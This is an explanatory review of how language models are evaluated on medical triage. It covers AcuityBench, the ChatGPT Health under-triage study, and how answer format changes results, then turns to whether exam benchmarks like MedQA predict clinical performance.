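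In one case, someone had pupils of different sizes after a blow to the head. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 agreed that the main question was whether the difference had always been there, which is harmless in some people, or was new and might mean bleeding in the skull. The reviewer chose D and GPT-5.4 chose A. In another case, a woman had passed through a doorway near a bat, and the question was whether it could have touched her. The reviewer chose A and GPT-5.4 chose D.

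Under the threshold rule, two people can identify the same danger and still choose different levels of care if they disagree about how likely it is or how bad each mistake would be. One question might also settle some of these disputes. A friend or an old photograph could show whether the pupils had always been unequal.

The models were much less divided than the physicians. Linzmayer and colleagues pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than half of these answers chose the same level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because repeated answers from one model aren't independent opinions. Still, a model's consistency on a case is poor evidence that doctors would agree with it.

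All 20 panel members coauthored the benchmark and practice emergency medicine, 17 of them in city hospitals. The labels they agreed on therefore reflect one specialty's judgment. Family doctors, who see far more minor illness, might set the lower levels differently. The panel did not review the 247 labels kept from older sources.

### Accuracy on the clear cases

Those 247 cases and the 450 agreed ones make 697, of which 170 have a boundary label and 527 have a single correct level. In April 2026, Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models the four levels with their definitions and asked them to choose the best one for each case. Exact matches ranged from 53.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, averaging 70.6%. Most wrong answers were off by one level. AI companies have released stronger models since, so these figures are a poor guide to how the best current models would score.

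Llama's score, at the bottom of that range, is only slightly better than the 49.7% a program would get by always answering "go to the emergency department now." That answer, level D, is correct in 262 of the 527 cases. Other tests with many emergencies have the same problem. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, from the clinical software company Cortico, tests whether models can identify which of 900 synthetic patients need prompt attention. Since 640 of them do, a program that flagged everyone would be right about 71% of the time.

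When Linzmayer and colleagues gave the four levels equal weight, every model's accuracy fell. Error rates ranged from 13% to 84.4% on true A cases and from below 1% to 34.4% on true D cases. Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B scored very well on C cases only because they answered C most of the time, regardless of the correct level.

Scores also depended on where the cases came from. The models averaged 79.4% on the HealthBench cases, three-quarters of which were emergencies, and 61.1% on the Reddit posts. Claude Opus 4.7 got 85.1% of the Reddit posts right, while Llama got 37.2%. Leaving out the Reddit posts moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth. Claude stayed first and Llama last under every such change, so the first and last places are more reliable than those in between.

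All five sources are public, so the models' training data may include some of the cases. The panel's new labels limit how much a model could have memorized, but some labels were kept from older sources.

### Scoring by direction of error

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini were almost equally accurate on the 527 clear cases. The case counts below are rounded from the published rates.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
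|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| Over-triage | 18.2% (96 cases) | 5.5% (29 cases) |
| Under-triage | 2.5% (13 cases) | 16.5% (87 cases) |

GPT-5-mini under-triaged more than six times as often as Gemini, which recognized 260 of the 262 emergencies.

Which model did better depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let each over-triage cost 1 unit and each under-triage cost *r* units, ignoring for simplicity how many levels off an answer was. The totals are:

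- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 96 + 13*r*
- GPT-5-mini: 29 + 87*r*

The two totals are equal when *r* is about 0.9, so Gemini does better on these cases for anyone who considers under-triage at least as bad as over-triage. If under-triage is ten times as bad, Gemini's total is 226 and GPT-5-mini's is 899.

Half the cases in this calculation are emergencies. Most people who ask a chatbot about symptoms probably aren't having an emergency, so in everyday use Gemini's cautious answers would cause many more needless visits for each emergency caught. A developer would have to repeat the calculation with a realistic mix of users, which is possible with separate error rates for each level of care but not with a single accuracy figure.

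Gemini was also more cautious than GPT-5-mini on the 170 boundary cases. Among answers that matched one of the two accepted levels, Gemini chose the more urgent level 74.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini chose it 37.2% of the time.

Linzmayer, Ramaswamy and three colleagues devoted a separate paper to this problem in 2026, *Aggregate benchmark scores obscure patient safety implications of errors across frontier language models*. Linzmayer and colleagues cite it when explaining why *AcuityBench* reports under-triage and over-triage separately. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* adds that unpredictable failures carry different risks from consistent ones.

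When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, the statistical tool gave each case the same Emergency Severity Index level every time, while the GPT-5.2 tool gave its most common level in an average of 85% of runs. Yet on the large set of visits, the statistical tool under-triaged more than twice as often as the GPT-5.2 tool. Its consistency makes its errors easier to find and correct, but doesn't help the patients who are assigned the wrong level.

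### Choosing a level and giving advice

Chatbot users don't normally ask for a choice between four letters, so Linzmayer and colleagues tested the same cases again in a conversational format, with the models replying in free text. They added "What is the urgency of this situation as described?" after each vignette or message to a doctor's office, but the conversations and forum posts needed no extra prompt. Another model, GPT-4.1, then read each reply and judged which level of care it advised.

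The table shows six of the 12 models. "Choice" means the model picked a level, and "chat" means it replied in free text.

| Model | Exact match, choice | Exact match, chat | Over-triage, choice | Over-triage, chat | Under-triage, choice | Under-triage, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 71.9% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 76.7% | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
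| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 67.7% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 16.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 78.0% | 25.1% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 61.9% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. When a model's two answers to the same case differed, the conversational answer was less urgent 91% of the time on average. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 77.2% in both formats, but its under-triage rate more than doubled in conversation.

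The ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model at choosing a level but ranked sixth in conversation, where Gemini 2.5 Flash came first. Five models were significantly more accurate in conversation, three were significantly more accurate when choosing a level, and four showed no significant difference. The conversational format improved accuracy on A and B cases, where less urgent advice is often right, and reduced it on C and D cases.

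In emergencies, the replies often started with a softer recommendation and gave the emergency warnings later. Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and that he is sweating. Such a reply would first suggest calling his doctor or going to an urgent care clinic. Several paragraphs later, it would list the signs that mean he should go to the emergency department, which might include sweating. He gets the right advice only if he reads that far and recognizes his symptoms. Otherwise, he calls his doctor's office and waits for a call back.

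The same order works well for a man with a runny nose. He reads first that he can rest at home, and then which symptoms should change his mind.

The researchers told GPT-4.1 to label each reply by its main recommendation, considering how direct and prominent any advice to seek emergency care was. A warning near the end would usually not be enough for a D. This rule seems reasonable for a reader who is frightened or in pain, but the study didn't test how patients read the replies. Patients may give the warnings more weight than GPT-4.1 did, or miss even a prominent one.

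The free-text format may not be the only cause of the shift. When models chose a level, the prompt included the same explanation of C and D that the physicians had received, but the conversations did not. Some models might give more urgent advice if the chatbot's instructions included that explanation. Still, most people will type their symptoms without adding definitions, and Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged 25.6% of cases when it wrote an ordinary reply, compared with 7.1% when it had the definitions and chose a level.

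Using a model as the judge adds some error. Two of the researchers labeled 132 replies without seeing GPT-4.1's labels. GPT-4.1 agreed with one of them on 74.8% of replies and with the other on 83.8%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 73.3%. These figures exclude replies that either labeler in a pair marked unclear. GPT-4.1's labels were on average very slightly more urgent than the researchers', so a bias toward less urgent labels probably doesn't explain the rise in under-triage.

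The researchers could also mark a reply as unclear if it didn't commit to any level of care. One did this once and the other 15 times. GPT-4.1 had to choose a level for every reply, so a few of the scores are probably for replies that gave the user no clear advice.

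## The ChatGPT Health study and the effect of answer format

The best-known test of a chatbot's level-of-care advice required it to choose one of four letters, as in a multiple-choice exam. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Another group gave the same emergencies to six other models and found under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on the wording of the question and the required answer format.

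### How the test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. That made 60 vignettes. Each had 16 variants, covering every combination of four features:

- the patient was a white or Black person
- the patient was a man or a woman
- a friend or relative had or had not commented on how serious the problem was
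- the patient did or did not face an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transportation

The researchers entered all 960 prompts into ChatGPT Health between January 9 and 11, 2026, starting two days after its launch. In each prompt, they told it to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, state its confidence, and choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question.

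Three physicians who co-wrote the study independently set the reference labels using published guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and the other half had two neighboring levels. The physicians agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). The *AcuityBench* panel agreed much less, but it labeled real forum posts as well as cases written for a test.

These are the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level:

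| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It never sent a home-care case to the emergency department, and it assigned level C to every emergency it under-triaged.

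### Answers that named the danger and advised waiting

Most of the missed emergencies involved a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had got only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with test results, the patient could blow out air at only about 60% of their personal best, and carbon dioxide was starting to build up in their blood, which can mean that a patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough.

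One ChatGPT Health answer described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. Other answers cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy describes the chatbot as "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable" in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026).

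The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) includes an answer in which the model recognized DKA but chose C: "Because DKA can escalate, you should get medical evaluation soon." By the study's labels, that level of care was wrong, but the same answer would have been marked correct on an exam question that asked only for the diagnosis.

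ChatGPT Health under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) in five of 16 answers when it had the laboratory results and in none when it had only the symptoms. Several of the five described normal results, such as potassium, as reassuring. These answers show that extra information doesn't always help, but five are too few to show that test results generally make the advice worse.

### Two patients behind the 52%

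The 52% comes from 33 of 64 answers. Those 64 answers cover only four vignettes, which describe two patients, each with and without test results:

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 under-triaged | 15 of 16 under-triaged |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 under-triaged | 0 of 16 under-triaged |

The 64 answers concern only two patients, and changing the patient's race or adding a transportation problem doesn't create a new medical case. The answers therefore provide much less information about emergencies in general than answers about 64 unrelated emergencies would, for which the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

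The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the headline rate depends heavily on the physicians' label for that case. If they had accepted either C or D for the asthma patient, only the DKA cases would remain, and the rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health correctly chose D in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would lower under-triage to 17%. The researchers ran this test more than two weeks after the main one, possibly on an updated model. They conclude that ChatGPT Health recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing. That fits the results, though two patients are a small basis for a general rule.

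The over-triage rate for home-care cases was 64.8% overall, but it was 34.4% when the vignettes included test results and 95.3% when they didn't. In one case, a 24-year-old had a sore throat for three days and a very slight fever. When the vignette included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, every answer was A (home care). Without the test, 13 of 16 answers advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, mostly to check for strep.

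The reference label was A both times. But a negative test is a good reason to stay at home, and under the threshold rule, removing a reassuring fact like this can change the right level of care. Some of the over-triage may therefore have been reasonable caution.

### When a friend says it's nothing

Another widely reported result concerns the comments from friends and relatives. In the 30 vignettes with two acceptable levels, the answer differed from the baseline in 8 of 240 cases (3.3%) without a comment and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

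An odds ratio compares the odds of an event under two conditions. The ratio calculated directly from these counts is about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for some vignettes being much easier to shift than others. The comment left the answer unchanged about 87% of the time.

Some comments played the symptoms down, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and others raised a false alarm. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the levels the physicians had accepted. In the clear cases where the patient needed care within 48 hours or sooner, comments had no significant effect on under-triage. So the study shows that a comment can change the recommendation in a borderline case, but it does not show that a friend's reassurance made ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

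The researchers also recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line when a patient described suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when no laboratory results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included, although the results had no bearing on the risk. ChatGPT Health chose C all 32 times, which the physicians accepted, so a score for level of care alone would not have revealed this problem.

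### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

In the journal's published *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer found the prompts unlike anything a real patient would write and suggested letting the model answer freely, then matching its advice to the four levels. The reviewer also questioned basing a major claim on four emergency vignettes. After the revision, they added that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most variations don't affect its answers.

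Another reviewer pointed out that people with a true emergency are more likely to call 911 than to consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some will ask anyway, since the tool is free, always available and open to urgent questions. They chose a fixed answer format so that nobody would have to interpret the answers, and confirmed that they had not tested any other prompt wording. They described the work as a stress test and listed the forced choice among its limitations.

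They also argued that real users, who leave out information, would probably get no better advice than the study's tidy vignettes produced. Missing information can cause errors, as the headache simulation showed. But real users also write differently from the vignettes and can answer questions, and the study didn't test the effect of either difference.

OpenAI's response was similar to the reviewers'. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. ChatGPT Health was then open to a limited number of users, and OpenAI said it was still improving the product's safety before a wider release. OpenAI added in Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that it continuously updates the model.

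The objection about follow-up questions is fair, because the prompt ruled them out. But such questions would have helped only if the chatbot had asked the right ones, and in *CARE-Bench* most models failed to ask when they should have. OpenAI's reply also doesn't explain why the model chose a visit within two days even though it had noticed rising carbon dioxide.

### The same asthma attack by letter and in free text

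Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the format mattered. Their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reports two experiments. For the earlier one, they used language models to write 17 new scenarios under the direction of a physician, who also checked them. Five models answered the scenarios in an exam-like format, where they had to choose a letter and could not ask questions. The models also replied in free text to messages written the way a patient might write. Two of the five, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged all the free-text replies, assigning each a level of care.

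Average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-like format and 70.1% in free text (*p* = 0.015). The gap was far larger for an asthma attack, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format without changing the medical facts:

| Model | Emergency advice, by letter | Emergency advice, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
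| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department every time it answered in its own words, but its letter answers alone would suggest that it could not recognize this emergency. No other single restriction in the prompt, such as the ban on questions, had an effect comparable to that of requiring a letter.

On the original study's DKA vignette without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all eight variants without a comment from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight variants with such a comment. Reassurance may therefore affect some models more than it affected ChatGPT Health.

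### The original vignettes in four formats

The larger experiment used the baseline versions of the original 60 vignettes, in which the patient was a white man and there was no comment and no obstacle to care. Six models answered them in four formats. The researchers used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a letter or free text. A physician checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that didn't.

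| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, the patient-style version with free-text answers scored slightly lower than the exact original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%, *p* = 0.020). The same patient-style messages produced the best result of all when the models answered with a letter, and removing the answer format from the original prompt made little difference to overall accuracy. There was a clear loss only when patient-style messages were combined with free-text answers.

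Overall accuracy moved by less than six percentage points across the four formats, while under-triage of the emergencies tripled.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four baseline emergency vignettes, and they argue that their results should be compared with this 25% rather than with 52%. The 25% is the right comparison, but it understates how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged such cases. One of its three correct answers was a D for the asthma patient without test results, the only D in 16 answers about that vignette.

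### When "be seen today" has to be a C or a D

When the models answered in free text, the under-triage rate on the emergencies was 50%, almost the same as the original study's headline figure. In every one of these apparent misses, the model advised the patient to get care the same day. For the DKA patient without test results, the models typically wrote that this looked like DKA, that he should check his glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. For the asthma patient without test results, they advised care within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

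The four-level scale has no level for this same-day advice, which falls between C and D. The researchers told the two judge models to score the main recommendation and ignore conditions such as "if your ketones are high", so the judges usually scored the advice as C. If they had scored all of it as D, under-triage would have been zero.

The two judges also sometimes disagreed on how to apply the rule. When the DKA patient's symptoms appeared in the original wording, one judge classified one of six free-text replies as emergency advice, and the other classified five of the same six that way.

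A physician on the research team reviewed a sample of the replies without knowing what the judges had decided. The physician read the two replies about these emergencies as recommending C, considered C appropriate and rated both safe. The physician also doubted that D was the right label for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. This is one coauthor's opinion against that of the three physicians who set the original labels, but the disagreement matters a great deal because the asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

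Whether the advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. A man with a glucose meter can check his blood sugar within minutes, learn that he needs a hospital and go. Someone who reads only "be seen today" may wait for an afternoon appointment. By a simple keyword count, 60% of all free-text replies told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question, but the test ended before the patient could answer.

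In the original study, ChatGPT Health had to choose between written definitions, and C allowed up to 48 hours, so its C answers can't be assumed to mean "today" as well. In some explanations, it recommended "prompt" care, which could mean this afternoon or tomorrow.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The 17 new scenarios used different cases. Their DKA patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, which is much harder to mistake for something minor than the original patient's thirst and mild nausea. Every model chose the emergency department for him in every trial.

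The earlier experiment also changed several things at once. Moving from the exam-like format to free text removed the models' background instructions as well as the answer letters, and one set of patient messages left out measurements. The later experiment kept the medical facts fixed and tested the wording separately from the answer format.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give most weight to the step in which a judge converts free-text answers into a letter. This step helps explain why free text scored worse than letters on the original vignettes. It can't explain the reversal by itself, because the earlier experiment scored free text the same way, and free text scored higher than letters. The difference probably comes from how the scoring interacts with the cases, since a conditional plan for a less obvious emergency is harder to classify than "Go to the emergency department."

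An earlier version of the paper, based only on the 17 scenarios, had a title that attributed triage failures to evaluation format, "not model capability". The current title uses "not only" instead, and the researchers no longer claim that natural conversation generally corrects a model's triage failures.

They also acknowledge that models generated a new answer for each format. When a model scores differently in two formats, its advice may have changed, the scoring may have treated similar advice differently, or both. The experiment can't fully separate these causes.

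A related study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), examined the internal workings of three small models that anyone can download. It compared their letter answers with their free-text answers to the same patient-style messages. Free text improved the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 percentage points but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10 points. It also lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 6.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

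The researchers could tell whether a case was an emergency from a model's internal activity as it read the case, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. The signal was weaker just before the model produced its letter. This suggests that a model can register an emergency and still choose the wrong letter, though the researchers leave open other explanations, and larger models may work differently.

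### Later evidence on ChatGPT Health

*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, by Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), reports that ChatGPT Health was 84.6% accurate and under-triaged 5.1% of 78 vignettes. Marimuthu and colleagues reused answers that Ramaswamy's group had already collected, took only the baseline variants and counted under-triage across all levels of care, including cases where it was impossible or unlikely. The 5.1% doesn't show an improvement on the 52%, because the two figures measure different things.

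OpenAI has since changed the product. In July 2026, the company began making it available to users across the United States, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The January results describe an early version, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of the current version's level-of-care advice, including whether it would send the asthma patient to the emergency department.

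### What this means for exam benchmarks

MedQA and MedMCQA also ask for one of several listed options, while a chatbot user gets free text. Changing only the answer format can take a model's score from 0% to 100% on an asthma attack, so a high multiple-choice score doesn't necessarily carry over to written advice. A fixed discount can't correct for this, because the effect differs between models and between cases. Answering with a letter lowered three models' scores on the asthma case but raised most models' scores on the original vignettes. In *AcuityBench*, all 12 models under-triaged more in free text.

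The instructions in the prompt also affected scores. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to think like a frontline clinician and separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% on the patient-style vignettes, the highest score in either experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7% with the same instruction, compared with 81.7% when it only had to give a letter. Each result comes from a single run, but a developer who reports a score from only one prompt may be reporting the effect of that prompt.

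None of these experiments used MedQA questions, so they don't show how much a MedQA score would change in free text. Scoring might have a smaller effect on MedQA, because a judge can easily find "chlamydia" in a paragraph but has to interpret "be seen today, or sooner if you get worse". The experiments also don't show that exam knowledge is useless for triage, or that a better format would remove the errors. If the original label is right, the models under-triaged the asthma patient without test results in most answers in all four formats.

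Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance. The model could then ask the man with diabetes for his glucose reading, get the same number every time, and give its final advice. *CARE-Bench* comes close by revealing cases in stages, but its patients disclose the next fact whether or not the model asks for it.

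## How well exam scores predict clinical performance

A test can be useful without including the task people care about if its scores help predict performance on that task. American colleges use the SAT, an entrance exam, because its scores help predict how applicants will do in college courses. MedQA could be useful in the same way if models that score higher on it also give better advice about where to seek care and how soon.

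### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for traits such as intelligence and depression, which cannot be measured directly. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's "medical knowledge" or "clinical reasoning" is also such a trait, and that researchers should test a benchmark before using it to test models. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, 60% relied on public benchmarks built from exams.

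The classical theory has three parts, which they illustrate with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s:

- **Content validity:** whether the questions cover the whole of what the test is meant to measure. One study found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well and two partly, but left out agitation.
- **Criterion validity:** whether the score predicts an outside measure, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis.
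- **Construct validity in the narrow sense:** whether differences in score come from differences in the trait itself. Scores should agree with other tests of the same trait and should not follow tests of unrelated ones.

Later theorists treat all three as evidence for construct validity in the broad sense. They also call a particular use of a score valid, rather than the test itself. MedQA scores might be valid for measuring how much textbook medicine a model knows but not for measuring how safely it advises patients.

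MedQA has weak content validity for level-of-care assignment because few of its questions are about where a patient should go. Its criterion validity, or how well its scores predict clinical performance, can only be established with data. Researchers have long compared doctors' licensing exam scores with their later performance, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work the same way for language models. Unlike a model with the same score, a doctor who passes has also spent years working with patients under supervision.

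### MedQA questions matched with hospital patients

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA's criterion validity with records from a large academic medical center. For each question, they searched for 10 progress notes in which a physician had listed the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, under "Assessment and Plan". This matched each question with 10 real patients whose care depended on the same knowledge.

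The table gives the results for seven models. The last column is a calculation from the other three, and rounding makes it approximate.

| Model | MedQA | All hospital cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
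| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Comparing the third column of figures with the second understates the link between exam answers and performance on real cases, because "all hospital cases" includes the ones matched to questions the model got right. Alaa and colleagues use this comparison to conclude that a correct exam answer does little to predict that performance. PMY MedLlama solved 45% of the cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly and about 9% when it hadn't. The difference was small for GPT-4 and Chimera Llama. But six of the seven models failed on more than half of the matching patients even when they had answered the exam question correctly.

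MedQA was much worse at ranking the models. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on hospital cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two rankings is about zero (−0.04), where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which lowered its score, but excluding it raises the correlation only to 0.12.

Seven old models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that two patients who share a diagnosis may not be clinically similar. But they plausibly attribute the drop in accuracy to the hospital notes, which had no answer options and contained many more medical concepts than the exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. The outcome was always a drug or a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show whether MedQA predicts level-of-care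 assignment.

### The link across 168 studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, looked for the same link in published research. They searched for papers from January 2023 to January 2025 that compared at least three language models on a clinical task. Of the 19,322 papers they found, 168 passed screening. These contained 702 evaluations of 85 models on 195 tasks. Kim and Yoon then collected each model's scores on nine medical and six general benchmarks.

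They measured the link within each task by Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on the benchmark and its rank on the clinical task. Larger evaluations had more weight in the overall figure. Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret, was also calculated. If there are no ties, (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs of models in which the one with the higher benchmark score also did better on the clinical task. The last column below uses this formula.

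| Benchmark | Content | Rank correlation with clinical tasks | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exam | 0.59 | 76% |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | 0.54 | 74% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.54 | 73% |
| HumanEval | Computer programming | 0.52 | 73% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 0.39 | 66% |

MedQA had the highest correlation of all 15 benchmarks. Choosing between two models by their MedQA scores would identify the better one about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance.

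Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems with no medical content, predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA scores did. They predicted it as well as MedMCQA scores and better than PubMedQA scores. MedQA and GSM8K also ranked the 51 models that had scores on both in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. This is a problem for construct validity in the narrow sense, because scores on a test of medical knowledge shouldn't follow scores on a test of arithmetic so closely. The likely explanation is that larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything, and much of MedQA's predictive power comes from identifying those models.

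General ability probably helps with level-of-care assignment too, so MedQA scores could still predict performance on that task to some extent. But a developer who cites a high MedQA score as evidence of medical ability in particular is mostly showing that the model is strong in general.

### How far to trust the 0.59

Many of the tasks counted as clinical were exams. Two-thirds of the 702 evaluations used multiple-choice questions, and 39% took their cases from board exams or quizzes. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 for tasks drawn from board exams and 0.54 for those drawn from clinical vignettes, so the overall correlation partly reflects how well one exam predicts another. The answer format mattered less than the source, with a correlation of 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks where experts rated the answers.

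Kim and Yoon had no published result for 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores they needed, so they estimated these from the models' other scores. Most of the gaps were in smaller subject tests such as anatomy, and MedQA scores were available for 129 of 138 models. Excluding the estimates hardly changes the correlations, which are then 0.60 for MedQA and 0.57 for GSM8K.

The small number of models per task, 3.6 on average, is a more serious limitation. With three models and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so each task's figure is very rough. Many papers also didn't specify which version of ChatGPT or another commercial model they had tested, so Kim and Yoon had to assume one based on the date.

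The correlation with MedQA also varied widely by type of task:

| Type of task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

Kim and Yoon did not include level of care as a category. The closest is overall management, which they define as long-term management and decision-making, but that is broader than deciding whether someone needs a hospital tonight. In a separate breakdown by specialty, the correlation with MedQA was also 0.48 for emergency and critical care (eight tasks) and 0.38 for general internal medicine (22 tasks). A chatbot that advises the public on level of care has to answer patients, cover general medicine and recognize emergencies, and the correlation was below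 average in all three areas.

More than half of the evaluations tested GPT models, and the study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its models ranged from small, weak ones to GPT-4, and models that differ so much in ability are much easier to rank with a benchmark.

### Present scores and saturation

The leading models now have very similar scores on MedQA. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, none of them Claude or Gemini. The table shows their best results alongside earlier figures.

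| | Best score, 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.7% | 86.1% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 83.8% | 73.7% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 81.6% | 81.2% | 78% |

Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first on MedQA, with a 95% confidence interval of 93.3% to 95.8%. Two DeepSeek models scored 94.4% and 94.0%. The intervals of these four models overlap on every benchmark in the study, so the scores don't show which is best.

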